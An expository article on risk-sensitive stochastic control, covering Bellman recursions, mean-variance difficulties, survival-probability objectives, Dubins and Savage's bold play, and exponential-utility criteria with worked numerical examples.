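# Risk-sensitive stochastic control and the probability of avoiding catastrophe

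## Controlled random processes, cost-to-go and objectives that are not sums

Stochastic control is the branch of applied mathematics that studies how to choose a sequence of actions for a process that depends partly on those actions and partly on chance. For example, a reservoir operator decides each month how much water to release without knowing how much rain will fall, and an insurer sets premiums without knowing next year's claims. In the standard theory, which dates from the 1950s, the controller tries to minimize the expected total cost. Risk-sensitive control deals with the same processes, but its objectives are non-linear functions of the whole trajectory, which is everything that happens from start to end. The main one is the survival probability, the chance that a catastrophic event, such as a dam bursting or an insurer becoming insolvent, has not occurred by a given time.

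### The controlled Markov chain and its recursion

The basic model is the controlled Markov chain. At each time t = 0, 1, 2, … the process is in some state x, the controller picks an action u, and the next state is y with probability p(y | x, u). This probability depends only on the present state and the chosen action, so the state must contain all the information about the past that is relevant to the future. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* compare the state to the positions and momenta of classical mechanics, which suffice to predict a body's motion without any record of its past.

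Finding the right state can take some thought. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, the mathematician Richard Bellman (1957) considered a machine with k possible sources of failure, where the chance of a breakdown or a defective item depends on the machine's age. His state is a list of k numbers, one for each source, that count the items the machine has produced since someone last examined that source. The controller needs all k numbers to work out the odds for the next item.

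A policy is a rule that picks the action from what the controller has observed so far. It is stationary if it uses only the present state and never changes with time. Each action has a cost c(x, u), and over a horizon of T periods the total cost is

C = c(x_0, u_0) + c(x_1, u_1) + … + c(x_{T−1}, u_{T−1}).

Comparing all policies one by one is infeasible even for small problems. With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 periods, there are 3^200 ways to assign an action to every state and time, which is more than 10^95. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) replaced this enumeration with what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first state and decision are, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the resulting state.

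To turn the principle into a calculation, let V_t(x) be the cost-to-go, the smallest expected cost from time t onwards for a process now in state x. After the last period there is nothing left to pay, so V_T(x) = 0. Now suppose that the controller is in state x at time t, has already spent an amount s, and chooses u. The expected total is

s + c(x, u) + E[cost from time t+1 onwards].

Additivity matters twice here. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so s adds the same amount to every option and drops out of the comparison. And the expected later cost is the average, over the possible next states, of the expected cost given each next state, a fact that probabilists call the tower property. The controller can therefore minimise separately in each next state, since lowering any one of the conditional costs can only lower their average. The best that anyone can do from state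 y is V_{t+1}(y), and so

V_t(x) = min over u of [ c(x, u) + Σ_y p(y | x, u) V_{t+1}(y) ].

This is the ordinary Bellman recursion. In the problem with 10^95 policies, it requires 600 evaluations of the bracket.

A small example is a machine that is either good or worn. A good machine costs 1 per period to run and has an even chance of being worn by the next period. A worn machine costs 5 per period to run and stays worn, but the owner can instead spend the period repairing it for 6, after which it is good. The horizon is three periods.

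| Periods left | Cost-to-go, good | Run if worn | Repair if worn | Best action if worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | run |
| 2 | 1 + ½·1 + ½·5 = 4 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 + 1 = 7 | repair |
| 3 | 1 + ½·4 + ½·7 = 6.5 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 6 + 4 = 10 | repair |

The owner should repair a worn machine except in the last period. How much the owner has spent so far makes no difference.

### What the mean leaves out

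The recursion keeps one number for each state and time, and very different futures can have the same number. A plan that loses 1 in each of 100 periods has an expected cost of 100, and so does a plan whose only risk is a 1% chance of a single loss of 10,000. A controller who minimises expected cost is indifferent between them, but most people do have a preference in such cases. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) give the example that most people prefer a sure reward of 50 to a 5% chance of 1,000, although the means are equal.

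Averaging over a long run does not eliminate the risk of a large loss. *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* argues that a long series of favourable bets makes a large gain virtually, but not completely, certain, and that the improbable loss becomes very great as the series grows.

The obvious fix was to include variance in the objective. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected the rule of maximising expected return because it never gives an investor a reason to diversify, since putting all the money into the security with the highest expected return does at least as well. He proposed that investors treat expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable. In the example above, the steady plan has variance 0 and the gamble has variance 990,000, so even a small penalty on variance distinguishes them.

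Markowitz worked with a single period. He also pointed out that the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means, whereas its variance includes a covariance for every pair of terms. Over many periods those pairs link costs at different dates, and this is where the trouble starts. If x_1 is the state after the first step, then

Var(C) = E[ Var(C | x_1) ] + Var( E[C | x_1] ).

A recursion could handle the average of the conditional variances. The rest of the variance measures how much the expected cost varies across the possible next states. The best action in one of those states therefore depends on what the controller would have done in the others, even though the process did not move to them.

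*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a two-stage example, stated in rewards. The controller can stop at once with nothing, or accept a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance and move to a second state, where it chooses between a sure 0 and a sure 1. The aim is to maximize the mean total reward subject to zero variance. A policy that looks only at the present state must stop at once and earn nothing, because its second choice can't depend on the first reward and so can't cancel that reward's variance. A policy that remembers the first reward can take 1 if it was 0 and take 0 if it was 1, so the total is always 1.

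The lucky controller in this example turns down a certain unit of reward. Once the second stage arrives, the plan no longer looks sensible even by its own criteria, because taking the sure 1 would give a higher mean with the same zero variance from then on. Mannor and Tsitsiklis note more generally that a decision maker with unexpectedly large early gains may seek losses later to keep the variance small. Randomising can also help, which it never does for an expected total cost. Suppose that one action's reward has mean 0 and variance 0, another's has mean 1 and variance 1, and the limit on the variance is ½. The only action that meets the limit by itself earns nothing, but choosing the better action with probability ¼, and the other action otherwise, earns ¼ on average and stays within the limit.

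Mean-variance control is also NP-hard in general, unlike the minimisation of an expected total. This means that no one knows an algorithm that solves every instance in reasonable time as the problem grows. Mannor and Tsitsiklis consider a process that half the time stops with a total of zero and otherwise passes through n stages, at each of which the controller must either gain or lose a given whole number r_i. The total has zero variance only if the controller can choose the signs so that the gains and losses cancel. This requires splitting the n numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

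Later work has found ways around the difficulty, though they have drawbacks. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, trace it to the tower property, which holds for conditional expectations but not for conditional variances. They call a plan time-consistent if it is still optimal for the remaining periods when those periods arrive. An investor who minimises variance minus a multiple of the mean can commit at the outset to the best overall plan, but later decisions under that plan always depend on the initial wealth. The investor can instead treat each later self as a separate player and look for a plan from which none of them wants to deviate. In their example with a single risky asset, the committed investor improves on holding only riskless bonds by 1.04^N − 1 over N periods, and the investor who plays against later selves improves by 0.04N. These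 improvements are 0.48 and 0.40 over 10 periods, and 6.1 and 2 over 50 periods.

Their own solution takes the whole probability distribution of wealth as the state. This makes the recursion work again, but Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, consider it computationally intractable because a distribution is such a large object. They instead guess the mean, penalise squared distance from the guess, add the accumulated reward to the state, solve the resulting ordinary problem, and revise the guess. In general this procedure reaches only a local optimum, though it found the global one in their portfolio and queueing experiments. It did not in inventory management.

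Even with unlimited computing power, variance would be an unreliable measure of catastrophic risk. A cost that is equally likely to be 1,095 or −895 has the same mean and (up to rounding) the same variance as a 1% chance of losing 10,000, but only the second can ruin someone with 5,000 in the bank.

### Utility, certainty equivalents and the sign of θ

An older approach changes the scale on which the decision maker values outcomes. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who has a lottery ticket that pays nothing or 20,000 ducats with equal probability, and asked whether he would value it at 10,000. A utility function U assigns a value to each amount of money, and the decision maker maximises the expected value of U. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is the sure amount that the decision maker values as much as the gamble, U⁻¹(E[U(X)]). If the man owns 1,000 ducats and his utility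 is the logarithm of his wealth, the ticket is worth about 3,583 ducats to him.

A risk-averse person has a certainty equivalent below the mean for rewards and above the mean for costs, since they would pay more than the mean cost to avoid the gamble. Economists measure risk aversion at wealth w by the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −U″(w)/U′(w). For logarithmic utility the coefficient is 1/w, so the rich are less averse to a given gamble than the poor. For exponential utility it does not depend on wealth.

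The exponential case leads to the criterion

(1/θ) log E[exp(θC)],

which is the certainty equivalent of the total cost C and which the controller tries to minimise. Here θ above 0 is averse to risk, θ below 0 seeks it, and θ near 0 gives the plain mean. For small θ the criterion is roughly the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. The steady plan has the value 100 whatever θ is. The 1% chance of losing 10,000 has the value 105 at θ = 0.00001, 170 at θ = 0.0001 and about 5,400 at θ = 0.001, while at θ = −0.001 a risk-seeking controller puts it at only 10.

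Sign conventions differ across the literature, so the sign needs checking each time. In Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's overview, a positive parameter also means risk aversion, but the formula is for rewards and has a minus sign inside the exponential. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* applies the formula to utilities without that minus sign, so negative values mean risk aversion. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) bases utility on γ^w for a reward w, with γ between 0 and 1 for risk aversion and above 1 for risk seeking.

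### Objectives that depend on the whole trajectory

Utility of the total cost is one family of objectives outside the ordinary recursion. Several others come up repeatedly in applications:

- The probability of never entering a bad set B of states. This is the expectation of a product, with a factor of 1 for each period outside B and 0 for each period inside it.
- The probability that the total cost stays under a threshold k. At k = 500 the steady plan is the better one, with probability 1 against 0.99. At k = 50 it is certain to fail, and the gamble succeeds 99 times in 100.
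- The expected exponential of the total cost, E[exp(θC)], which is again the expectation of a product, since the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials.
- The worst cost met on the way, for instance the highest level that a river reaches during a season.

In many problems, catastrophe can strike in any state rather than only in certain ones. The hazard h(x, u) is the rate at which it strikes in state x under action u, and the probability of surviving a period with hazard h is exp(−h). A machine with a 2% chance of breaking down on the next item has a hazard of −log 0.98, or about 0.0202. Probabilities of surviving successive periods multiply, so hazards add. If the hazards along a trajectory sum to an accumulated hazard H, the process survives that trajectory with probability exp(−H).

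For a threshold objective, the controller needs to know more than the present state. An owner with a budget of 100 who has spent 95 should not treat a worn machine the same way as an owner who has spent 10, even if the machines are identical. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe the standard remedy for a utility of the total, which is to add the running total to the state, and they mention the exponential as a special case that does not need it. Enlarging the state can make a small problem very large, because the controller then needs an entry for every combination of state and past spending. It therefore matters a great deal which objectives still allow a recursion on the present state alone, a question that does not arise in the ordinary theory.

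## Maximising the chance of survival by dynamic programming, 1950s and 1960s

One of the earliest problems in dynamic programming involved a catastrophe, in the form of a machine that may break each time it is used. Bellman was working on it in 1951 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. In the problem, an owner has one mining machine and two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, which hold amounts x and y of gold. Each time the owner uses the machine in Anaconda, it survives with probability p and brings up a fraction r of the gold there. Otherwise it breaks for good and brings up nothing. In Bonanza the probability is q and the fraction is s. The owner wants to maximise the expected amount of gold mined before the machine breaks.

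According to Klein (2007), in *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing*, the gold-mining problem was a cover story in which the machine stood for a bomber carrying an atomic bomb and the mines for two targets. In their calculations, planners gave no credit for a bomber shot down before it reached its target, just as the broken machine brings up no gold.

### The gold-mining problem

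Let f(x, y) be the expected amount of gold under the best policy. It satisfies

f(x, y) = max{ p[rx + f((1−r)x, y)], q[sy + f(x, (1−s)y)] }.

The probability p multiplies both the immediate gain and the value of future mining. Each use of the machine therefore puts at risk all the gold it could mine later.

Bellman and Lehman (1953), in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, find the best policy by comparing two orders of work. Using Anaconda once, then Bonanza once, and continuing optimally is worth

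prx + pqsy + pq f((1−r)x, (1−s)y).

The reverse order is worth

qsy + pqrx + pq f((1−r)x, (1−s)y).

Both orders leave the same gold in the ground and the same chance pq of a working machine, so the last terms cancel. Anaconda should come first if

prx/(1−p) > qsy/(1−q).

Each side is the expected yield of one use divided by the probability that this use breaks the machine. (Bellman's 1954 paper has 1−r and 1−s in the denominators, which is a misprint.)

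For example, suppose both mines hold 100 units of gold. The machine survives a use in Anaconda with probability 0.9 and brings up a fifth of the remaining gold, while in Bonanza it survives with probability 0.6 and brings up half. The expected yield of the first use is 18 in Anaconda and 30 in Bonanza. But the ratios of expected yield to the probability of losing the machine are 18/0.1 = 180 and 30/0.4 = 75, so the owner should start with Anaconda. One use of each mine in that order yields 45 on average, and the reverse order yields 40.8. After four uses, Anaconda's ratio drops below 75, and the owner should switch to Bonanza.

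The rule does not extend to every problem of this kind. Bellman reports that Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro found a counterexample among more complicated decision processes, and Bellman and Lehman give a similar warning. Bellman and Lehman also consider an owner who maximises the expected value of some function of the total amount mined. This requires adding the amount already mined to the state. They single out the exponential function as an important special case.

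### Games of survival

In the gold-mining problem, survival matters only because a working machine can earn more gold. Other work at RAND made survival the goal. In a game of survival, two players with limited money repeat a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, until one of them has nothing left. Suppose that they hold R between them and that the first player holds r. Let φ(r) be the probability that the first player ruins the second when both play as well as they can. Milnor and Shapley (1956), in *On Games of Survival*, study the equation

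φ(r) = val[ φ(r + a_ij) ], with φ(r) = 0 for r ≤ 0 and φ(r) = 1 for r ≥ R.

Here a_ij is the amount that the first player wins by choosing row i when the opponent chooses column j, and val is the highest average that the first player can guarantee by choosing rows at random with suitable probabilities. In this equation, a player judges each possible win or loss only by how it changes the probability of ruining the opponent.

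Avoiding ruin is different from ruining the opponent, because a game can go on forever. In one of Milnor and Shapley's examples, the first player can either play a fair matching game for one unit or choose a row of zeros, which leaves both fortunes unchanged. Choosing the zeros every time guarantees survival. To ruin the opponent, however, the player has to play the matching game, and a player who starts with 10 of the 100 units succeeds with probability 0.1. Both answers satisfy the equation and its boundary conditions, so the choice between them depends on the value assigned to a game that never ends.

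Milnor and Shapley prove that this choice makes no difference if the matrix contains no zeros, meaning that money changes hands in every round. The RAND report *Games of Survival* shows that the two aims are also equivalent in two-by-two games.

### The recursion for survival to a fixed time

With a fixed horizon T, the problem of endless play disappears. Let the indicator I(x) be 1 if the state x is safe, meaning outside the bad set B, and 0 if it is not. For a process that starts in a safe state, the probability of surviving to time T is the expected product

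E[ I(x_1) × I(x_2) × … × I(x_T) ].

Let V_t(x) be the highest probability of surviving from time t to time T for a process in the safe state x at time t. No time remains at T, so V_T(x) = 1. At any earlier time, the product of the indicators up to the present is 1 if the process has survived so far and 0 if it has not, in which case no action can help. This product multiplies the result of every available action by the same number, so the past does not affect the ranking of the actions, just as money already spent did not affect it when the objective was a sum.

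The tower property does the rest. The controller takes an action u, the process moves to y with probability p(y | x, u), and if y is safe the best chance of surviving from there is V_{t+1}(y). Hence

V_t(x) = max over u of Σ_{safe y} p(y | x, u) V_{t+1}(y), with V_T(x) = 1.

This recursion is multiplicative because it multiplies the value of the future by a factor for the present step instead of adding the two. The factor here is 1 or 0, but the argument also works with factors in between, such as exp(−h) for a hazard that builds up gradually.

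The problem can also be written as an ordinary expected-reward problem. A single state called "dead", which the process can never leave, replaces all the bad states. The process earns a reward of 1 at time T if it is in any other state, and there are no other rewards. The expected total reward is then the probability of being alive at time T. The ordinary Bellman recursion sums over all next states, including "dead", but "dead" has value 0, so the sum reduces to the one above.

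In *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, Ross (1972) applies this device to gambling problems, with a reward of 1 for reaching a target or for still being able to play at a given time. With this device, maximising the probability of survival to a fixed time needs no new theory. The controller can ignore everything that happened before the present state, and gains nothing by randomising.

Without a fixed horizon, the optimality equation can have false solutions. Ross gives an example in terms of costs that is easily restated in terms of survival. Suppose that a controller can either stay put in complete safety or take a step that is certain to be fatal, and wants to minimise the probability of ever dying. Always taking the fatal step leads to death with probability 1, and staying put once before following that policy does not change the probability. The policy therefore satisfies the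 optimality equation, though it is the worst one possible. A finite horizon excludes this false solution, because V_T = 1 makes staying put worth 1 in the last period, and hence in every earlier one.

Ross shows that if all rewards are non-negative, as with a reward of 1 for reaching a target, a policy is optimal exactly when its expected reward satisfies the optimality equation.

### Wait or repair

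A small example illustrates the recursion. A system is either normal or strained, and it can fail permanently. The controller has a choice only when the system is strained. The table gives the probabilities for one period.

| Present state and action | Normal next | Strained next | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Strained, wait | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Strained, repair | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

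Repairing is twice as likely as waiting to cause a failure in the present period, but it usually restores the system to normal. With one period left, only the immediate risk counts, so waiting is better, with a survival probability of 0.95 against 0.90. With two periods left, waiting gives

0.15 × 0.99 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.9085,

and repairing gives

0.85 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.8890.

Continuing backwards gives the following values.

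| Periods left | Survival from normal | Wait if strained | Repair if strained | Best action if strained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9900 | 0.9500 | 0.9000 | wait |
| 2 | 0.9765 | 0.9085 | 0.8890 | wait |
| 3 | 0.9606 | 0.8733 | 0.8755 | repair |
| 4 | 0.9433 | 0.8445 | 0.8603 | repair |

The best action changes because a repair is a risky investment. Let V(N) and V(S) be the survival probabilities from normal and from strained over the periods that remain after the present one. Subtracting the value of waiting from the value of repairing gives

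0.70 V(N) − 0.75 V(S).

Repairing is therefore better when V(S)/V(N) is below 0.70/0.75, or about 0.933. If the present period is the last, the ratio is 1, because the system's final state doesn't matter as long as it hasn't failed. With one more period to come the ratio is 0.960, and with two more it is 0.930, just low enough to justify the repair. The ratio falls because a strained system has more time to fail when more periods remain.

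No stationary policy is optimal over three periods starting from the strained state. Always waiting gives a survival probability of 0.8733, and always repairing gives 0.8705. The best plan, which gives 0.8755, is to repair now but wait if the system is strained in either of the last two periods. Klein reports that Bellman drew a similar conclusion from his work on allocation, namely that the best use of resources depends on how much is left and how much time remains.

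### Bold play

In 1956, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage began studying a gambler's survival in a casino. They published the work in 1965 as *How to Gamble If You Must*. *Optimal Gambling Systems* credits them as the first to systematically formulate and solve the problem of optimal gambling strategies.

Suppose that a gambler has a fraction x of some target sum and must reach the whole of it. In each round the gambler stakes an amount s, gains s with probability p and loses s otherwise. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* tells the story of a debtor who has to repay a loan shark to stay alive, so that reaching the target means surviving. The best probability of success V satisfies

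V(x) = max over s of [ p V(x+s) + (1−p) V(x−s) ], with V(0) = 0 and V(1) = 1.

The stake can't exceed the gambler's fortune, x, or the amount still needed to reach the goal, 1−x. Dubins and Savage proved that if p is at most ½, the gambler can do no better than always stake the smaller of these two amounts, a strategy they called bold play.

Under bold play, a gambler with a quarter of the target stakes all of it and, after a win, stakes the resulting half. The gambler reaches the target only by winning both bets, so for p = 0.45 the probability of success is 0.45² = 0.2025.

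Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article named after the book, gives the formula for a gambler who always stakes one unit. With x units at the start, a target of a units and q = 1−p, the probability of success is

((q/p)^x − 1)/((q/p)^a − 1).

Stakes of 1% of the target correspond to x = 25 and a = 100, and the formula gives about 3 in 10 million.

A short calculation explains why small stakes do so badly. A bet at these odds loses 10% of the stake on average. Measured in units of the target, the gambler's final fortune is either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability of success. Therefore

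probability of success = 0.25 − 0.10 × expected total amount staked.

Bold play stakes 0.25 in the first round and, with probability 0.45, another 0.5 in the second. The average total stake is 0.475, and the formula again gives 0.2025. A gambler who stakes 1% of the target at a time plays about 250 rounds on average, which brings the total staked to about 2.5 times the target. Because of the casino's advantage, this gambler loses practically the whole starting fortune on average.

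| Stake in each round | Expected total staked, in targets | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 0.475 | 0.2025 |
| 25% of the target | 0.70 | 0.180 |
| 5% of the target | 2.18 | 0.032 |
| 1% of the target | 2.50 | 0.0000003 |

To prove that bold play is optimal, let F(x) be its probability of success from x. It suffices to show that changing only the first stake never helps, which means that

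p F(x+s) + (1−p) F(x−s) ≤ F(x)

for every allowed stake s. If this holds, then under any other strategy the average value of F never rises from one round to the next. When play ends, F is 1 for a gambler who reached the target and 0 for one who is ruined, so its final average is the other strategy's probability of success. That probability cannot exceed F(x), the value at the start. The hard part is to check the inequality, since F has no simple formula. Siegrist does so first for fortunes such as 3/8, whose denominators are powers of 2, and then extends the result to all fortunes by continuity.

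Other strategies are as good as bold play. A bold gambler who has 3/8 of the target stakes the full 3/8. The gambler can instead stake 1/8, which leads to 1/2 after a win or 1/4 after a loss, and play boldly from there. Both choices reach the target with probability 0.314. Siegrist constructs infinitely many optimal strategies in a similar way, but in all of them the gambler stakes everything when holding exactly half the target.

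### Why survival can demand large gambles

Maximising a probability can thus lead to behaviour that looks reckless. A person who maximised expected wealth would refuse every bet in this casino and keep the quarter. The bold gambler gives up 0.0475 of expected wealth, and accepts almost an 80% chance of losing everything, for a 20% chance of reaching the target. This is reasonable for a debtor who will die without the full sum, because having 99% of the money is no better than having none.

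If the odds favour the gambler, small stakes are better instead. Ross proves that when p is at least ½ and stakes must be whole units, always staking one unit maximises the chance of reaching any target. With p = 0.55, a gambler who starts with a quarter of the target reaches it with probability 0.993 by staking 1% of the target each time, but with probability only 0.3025 by bold play. Smaller stakes allow more rounds, which helps whichever side has the advantage.

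The argument also holds without a target. Ross also considers a gambler who only wants to keep playing. Suppose the gambler has 2 units and wins each round with probability 0.1. Staking one unit at a time gives a probability of 0.0442 of being able to play at least five rounds. Staking both units first, then one at a time after a win, raises it to 0.1. For at least four rounds, however, staking one unit at a time from the start is better, with probability 0.19 against 0.1. As in the wait-or-repair example, the larger immediate risk is better when the horizon is longer.

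In this example, maximising the chance of surviving to a given time and maximising the expected survival time require different policies. Ross shows that unit stakes maximise the expected number of rounds when the odds are unfavourable. The gambler with 2 units plays an average of 2.5 rounds with unit stakes, but 1.5 when staking both units first.

Deadlines also change the best strategy in favourable games. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) distinguishes between reaching a target eventually and reaching it within T rounds. A gambler who starts with a quarter of the target and stakes 1% of the target each round needs at least 75 rounds to reach it, however high the chance of winning each bet. If only two rounds are allowed, the gambler can reach the target only by bold play.

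Bold play is sensitive to the details of the problem, even when the odds are unfavourable:

- If the casino limits each stake to the target divided by a whole number, the gambler should still play as boldly as the limit allows. But *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that this need not be optimal for other limits, such as those strictly between a quarter and a third of the target.
- If the debt grows with every bet, one would expect haste to favour bold play. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* reports the surprising result that bold play is then not always optimal.
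- If the probability of winning depends on the gambler's fortune, bold play can fail even though every bet is unfavourable, a result that *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* attributes to Dubins.

But bold play can still be optimal when the number of rounds is limited. *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2016) covers both limited playing time and discounting, and proves that bold play remains optimal if the probability of winning is at most ½ and a win pays no more than the stake.

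None of these gamblers has a safe way to reach the target. Ross adds one by letting the gambler work for a fixed wage, earning one unit after a set number of periods. If p is at most ½, the gambler reaches the target soonest on average by always working, and is certain to reach it. If the gambler may work only when broke, bold play is again the best policy.

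## Exponential utility enters control, 1972

The expected exponential of a total cost has a multiplicative recursion like the one for survival, and Bellman and Lehman had already singled out the exponential in their work on gold mining. Exponential utility in control became a subject of its own with *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), in which Howard, at Stanford University, and Matheson, at the Stanford Research Institute, studied a controller who maximises the certainty equivalent of the total reward instead of its mean. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, the paper gave the field its name. It solves finite-duration problems by working backwards from the end and gives a policy iteration method for infinite horizons.

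### Adding a fixed sum to every prize

Howard and Matheson start from an assumption about preferences. Suppose that a decision maker values a lottery ticket at 32, and that someone then adds 100 to every prize, including the prize of zero. The decision maker should now value the ticket at 132. In general, for any gamble X and any fixed sum Δ,

certainty equivalent of (X + Δ) = certainty equivalent of X, plus Δ.

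The reading notes *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024) call this the delta property. It seems reasonable, because the extra 100 is certain and so should not change anyone's attitude to the uncertain part. But it is very restrictive, because only linear and exponential utility functions satisfy it.

To see why, fix an amount h and consider a bet that gains h with probability p and loses h otherwise. Let p be the probability at which a person with wealth x is indifferent between taking the bet and leaving it. By the delta property, p is the same at every level of wealth. In terms of the utility function U, indifference means that

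U(x) = p U(x+h) + (1−p) U(x−h),

which rearranges to

U(x+h) − U(x) = r [U(x) − U(x−h)], with r = (1−p)/p.

Each step of h therefore adds r times as much utility as the step before. If p is ½, then r is 1, every step adds the same amount, and utility is linear. Otherwise the additions form a geometric sequence, so U(x) = A + B r^(x/h) for some constants A and B whenever x is a multiple of h. Steps of h/2 follow the same rule with ratio √r, so the formula also holds at multiples of h/2, then of h/4, and so on. Because utility always increases with money, the formula must also hold at every amount in between. If we define γ as −(log r)/h, then r^(x/h) becomes exp(−γx), and γ is positive for someone who is averse to risk.

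Harvey (1987) gives essentially this proof in *Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes*. It doesn't assume that U is smooth, or even continuous. Continuity is needed if one asks people for their certainty equivalents instead of the probability p, and Harvey constructs increasing functions with jumps that pass the certainty-equivalent test. Harvey credits earlier versions of the condition to Pfanzagl, Pratt and Arrow, so economists knew the link between constant risk aversion and exponential utility before control theorists took it up.

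The derivation also gives a way to measure γ, since p = 1/(1 + exp(−γh)). Someone with γ = 0.001 accepts a bet of 100 at even stakes if the chance of winning is above 52.5%. With γ = 0.01, the chance must be above 73.1%.

All this assumes that people maximise expected utility. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) drops that assumption and instead requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when a fixed sum, or an independent gamble with mean zero, is added to both. The certainty equivalent is then a weighted average of the certainty equivalents under exponential utility with different values of γ.

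### How large the correction is

For a total reward R, the certainty equivalent is

−(1/γ) log E[exp(−γR)].

With rewards as negative costs, this is the exponential criterion with θ = γ and the sign reversed, so maximising it is the same as minimising that criterion.

Take the ticket that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Its mean is 50, and its certainty equivalent is

−(1/γ) log(0.95 + 0.05 exp(−1000γ)).

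This is about 32 at γ = 0.001 and about 5 at γ = 0.01. The exponential depends only on the product of γ and the prize, so one can't interpret a value of γ without knowing the units and size of the stakes.

For costs and small θ, the criterion has a simple expansion. Write C = m + D, where m is the mean cost and D is the deviation from it. By the delta property, m comes out of the criterion unchanged, which leaves (1/θ) log E[exp(θD)]. Since D has mean zero,

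E[exp(θD)] = 1 + (θ²/2) E[D²] + (θ³/6) E[D³] + …

Taking the logarithm and dividing by θ gives

(1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] = m + (θ/2) Var(C) + (θ²/6) E[D³] + …

The next term is θ³/24 times (E[D⁴] − 3 Var(C)²). The criterion thus depends on every moment of the cost, and the third moment matters most for rare disasters. The third moment is large and positive when the cost is usually a little below its mean and occasionally far above it.

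For larger θ, the criterion assigns different values to the 1% chance of losing 10,000 and the even chance of losing 1,095 or gaining 895, although the two have nearly the same mean and variance.

| θ | Mean plus θ/2 times variance | Even chance of 1,095 or −895 | 1% chance of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 105.0 | 105.0 | 105.1 |
| 0.0001 | 149.5 | 149.4 | 170.4 |
| 0.001 | 595 | 530 | 5,399 |

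At θ = 0.0001, the third-moment term adds 16 to the value of the rare loss and the fourth-moment term adds 4. Together they account for nearly all of the difference. At θ = 0.001, the expansion is useless for this gamble because θ times the possible loss is 10.

The approximation can also fail badly for rewards. The lottery ticket has a variance of 47,500, so at γ = 0.01 the mean minus γ/2 times the variance is −187.5. A person who followed this rule would pay to get rid of a ticket that cannot lose money. The exact certainty equivalent avoids this problem because it always lies between the smallest and the largest prize.

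The logarithm and the division by θ are needed to recover the mean. As θ approaches 0, exp(θC) approaches 1 for every policy, so the expected exponential by itself no longer distinguishes between them. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, work with the expected exponential and warn for this reason that a parameter of zero is not the risk-neutral case. (They also call positive values risk-seeking when minimising the expected exponential of a cost, which is the reverse of the usual labels.)

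### The multiplicative recursion

Suppose that the controller is in state x at time t, has already spent s, and chooses u. Let C′ be the cost from time t+1 onwards. The expected exponential of the total is

E[exp(θ(s + c(x, u) + C′))] = exp(θs) × exp(θc(x, u)) × E[exp(θC′)].

The factor exp(θs) is positive and the same for every action, so the best action does not depend on the cost accumulated so far.

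For θ above 0, minimising the criterion is the same as minimising the expected exponential. Let V_t(x) be the smallest expected exponential of the cost from time t onwards. Nothing remains to be paid at T, so V_T(x) = exp(0) = 1. If the process moves to y, the best that the controller can do from there is V_{t+1}(y), and by the tower property

V_t(x) = min over u of exp(θc(x, u)) Σ_y p(y | x, u) V_{t+1}(y).

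For θ below 0, dividing by θ reverses the order, so the controller takes the maximum instead.

The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* (2024) point out that one can absorb the cost into the transition matrix by replacing each probability p(y | x, u) with exp(θc(x, u)) p(y | x, u). The recursion then has no separate cost term. The matrix entries are still non-negative, but the rows no longer add up to 1.

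Taking logarithms returns the values to units of cost. With W_t(x) = (1/θ) log V_t(x), the recursion becomes

W_t(x) = min over u of [ c(x, u) + (1/θ) log Σ_y p(y | x, u) exp(θW_{t+1}(y)) ].

This is the ordinary Bellman recursion, except that the certainty equivalent of the next cost-to-go replaces its mean. For small θ, this certainty equivalent is roughly the mean of W_{t+1} plus θ/2 times its variance. The recursion therefore adds a penalty at each step for uncertainty about where the process goes next.

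Under the exponential criterion, unlike the mean-variance objective, the controller never has a reason to turn down a guaranteed gain. The logarithm above increases with every W_{t+1}(y), so improving any one next state never makes the overall result worse, and the controller can optimise each state separately.

A machine that is either working or broken illustrates the calculation. Running it fast costs 1 per period, with a 2% chance that it will be broken in the next period. Running it carefully costs 3 per period, with no such risk. Repairing it costs 60 and takes one period. The owner has θ = 0.02.

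With one period left, the owner of a working machine runs it fast, since a later breakdown costs nothing, and V is exp(0.02) = 1.0202. If the machine is broken, V is exp(1.2) = 3.3201. With two periods left and a working machine, running fast gives

exp(0.02) × (0.98 × 1.0202 + 0.02 × 3.3201) = 1.0877,

and running carefully gives

exp(0.06) × 1.0202 = 1.0833.

The owner should run the machine carefully, because the risk-adjusted cost is 4.00, compared with 4.21 for running it fast. An owner who minimised expected cost would run it fast, since the expected cost is then 3.18 rather than 4.

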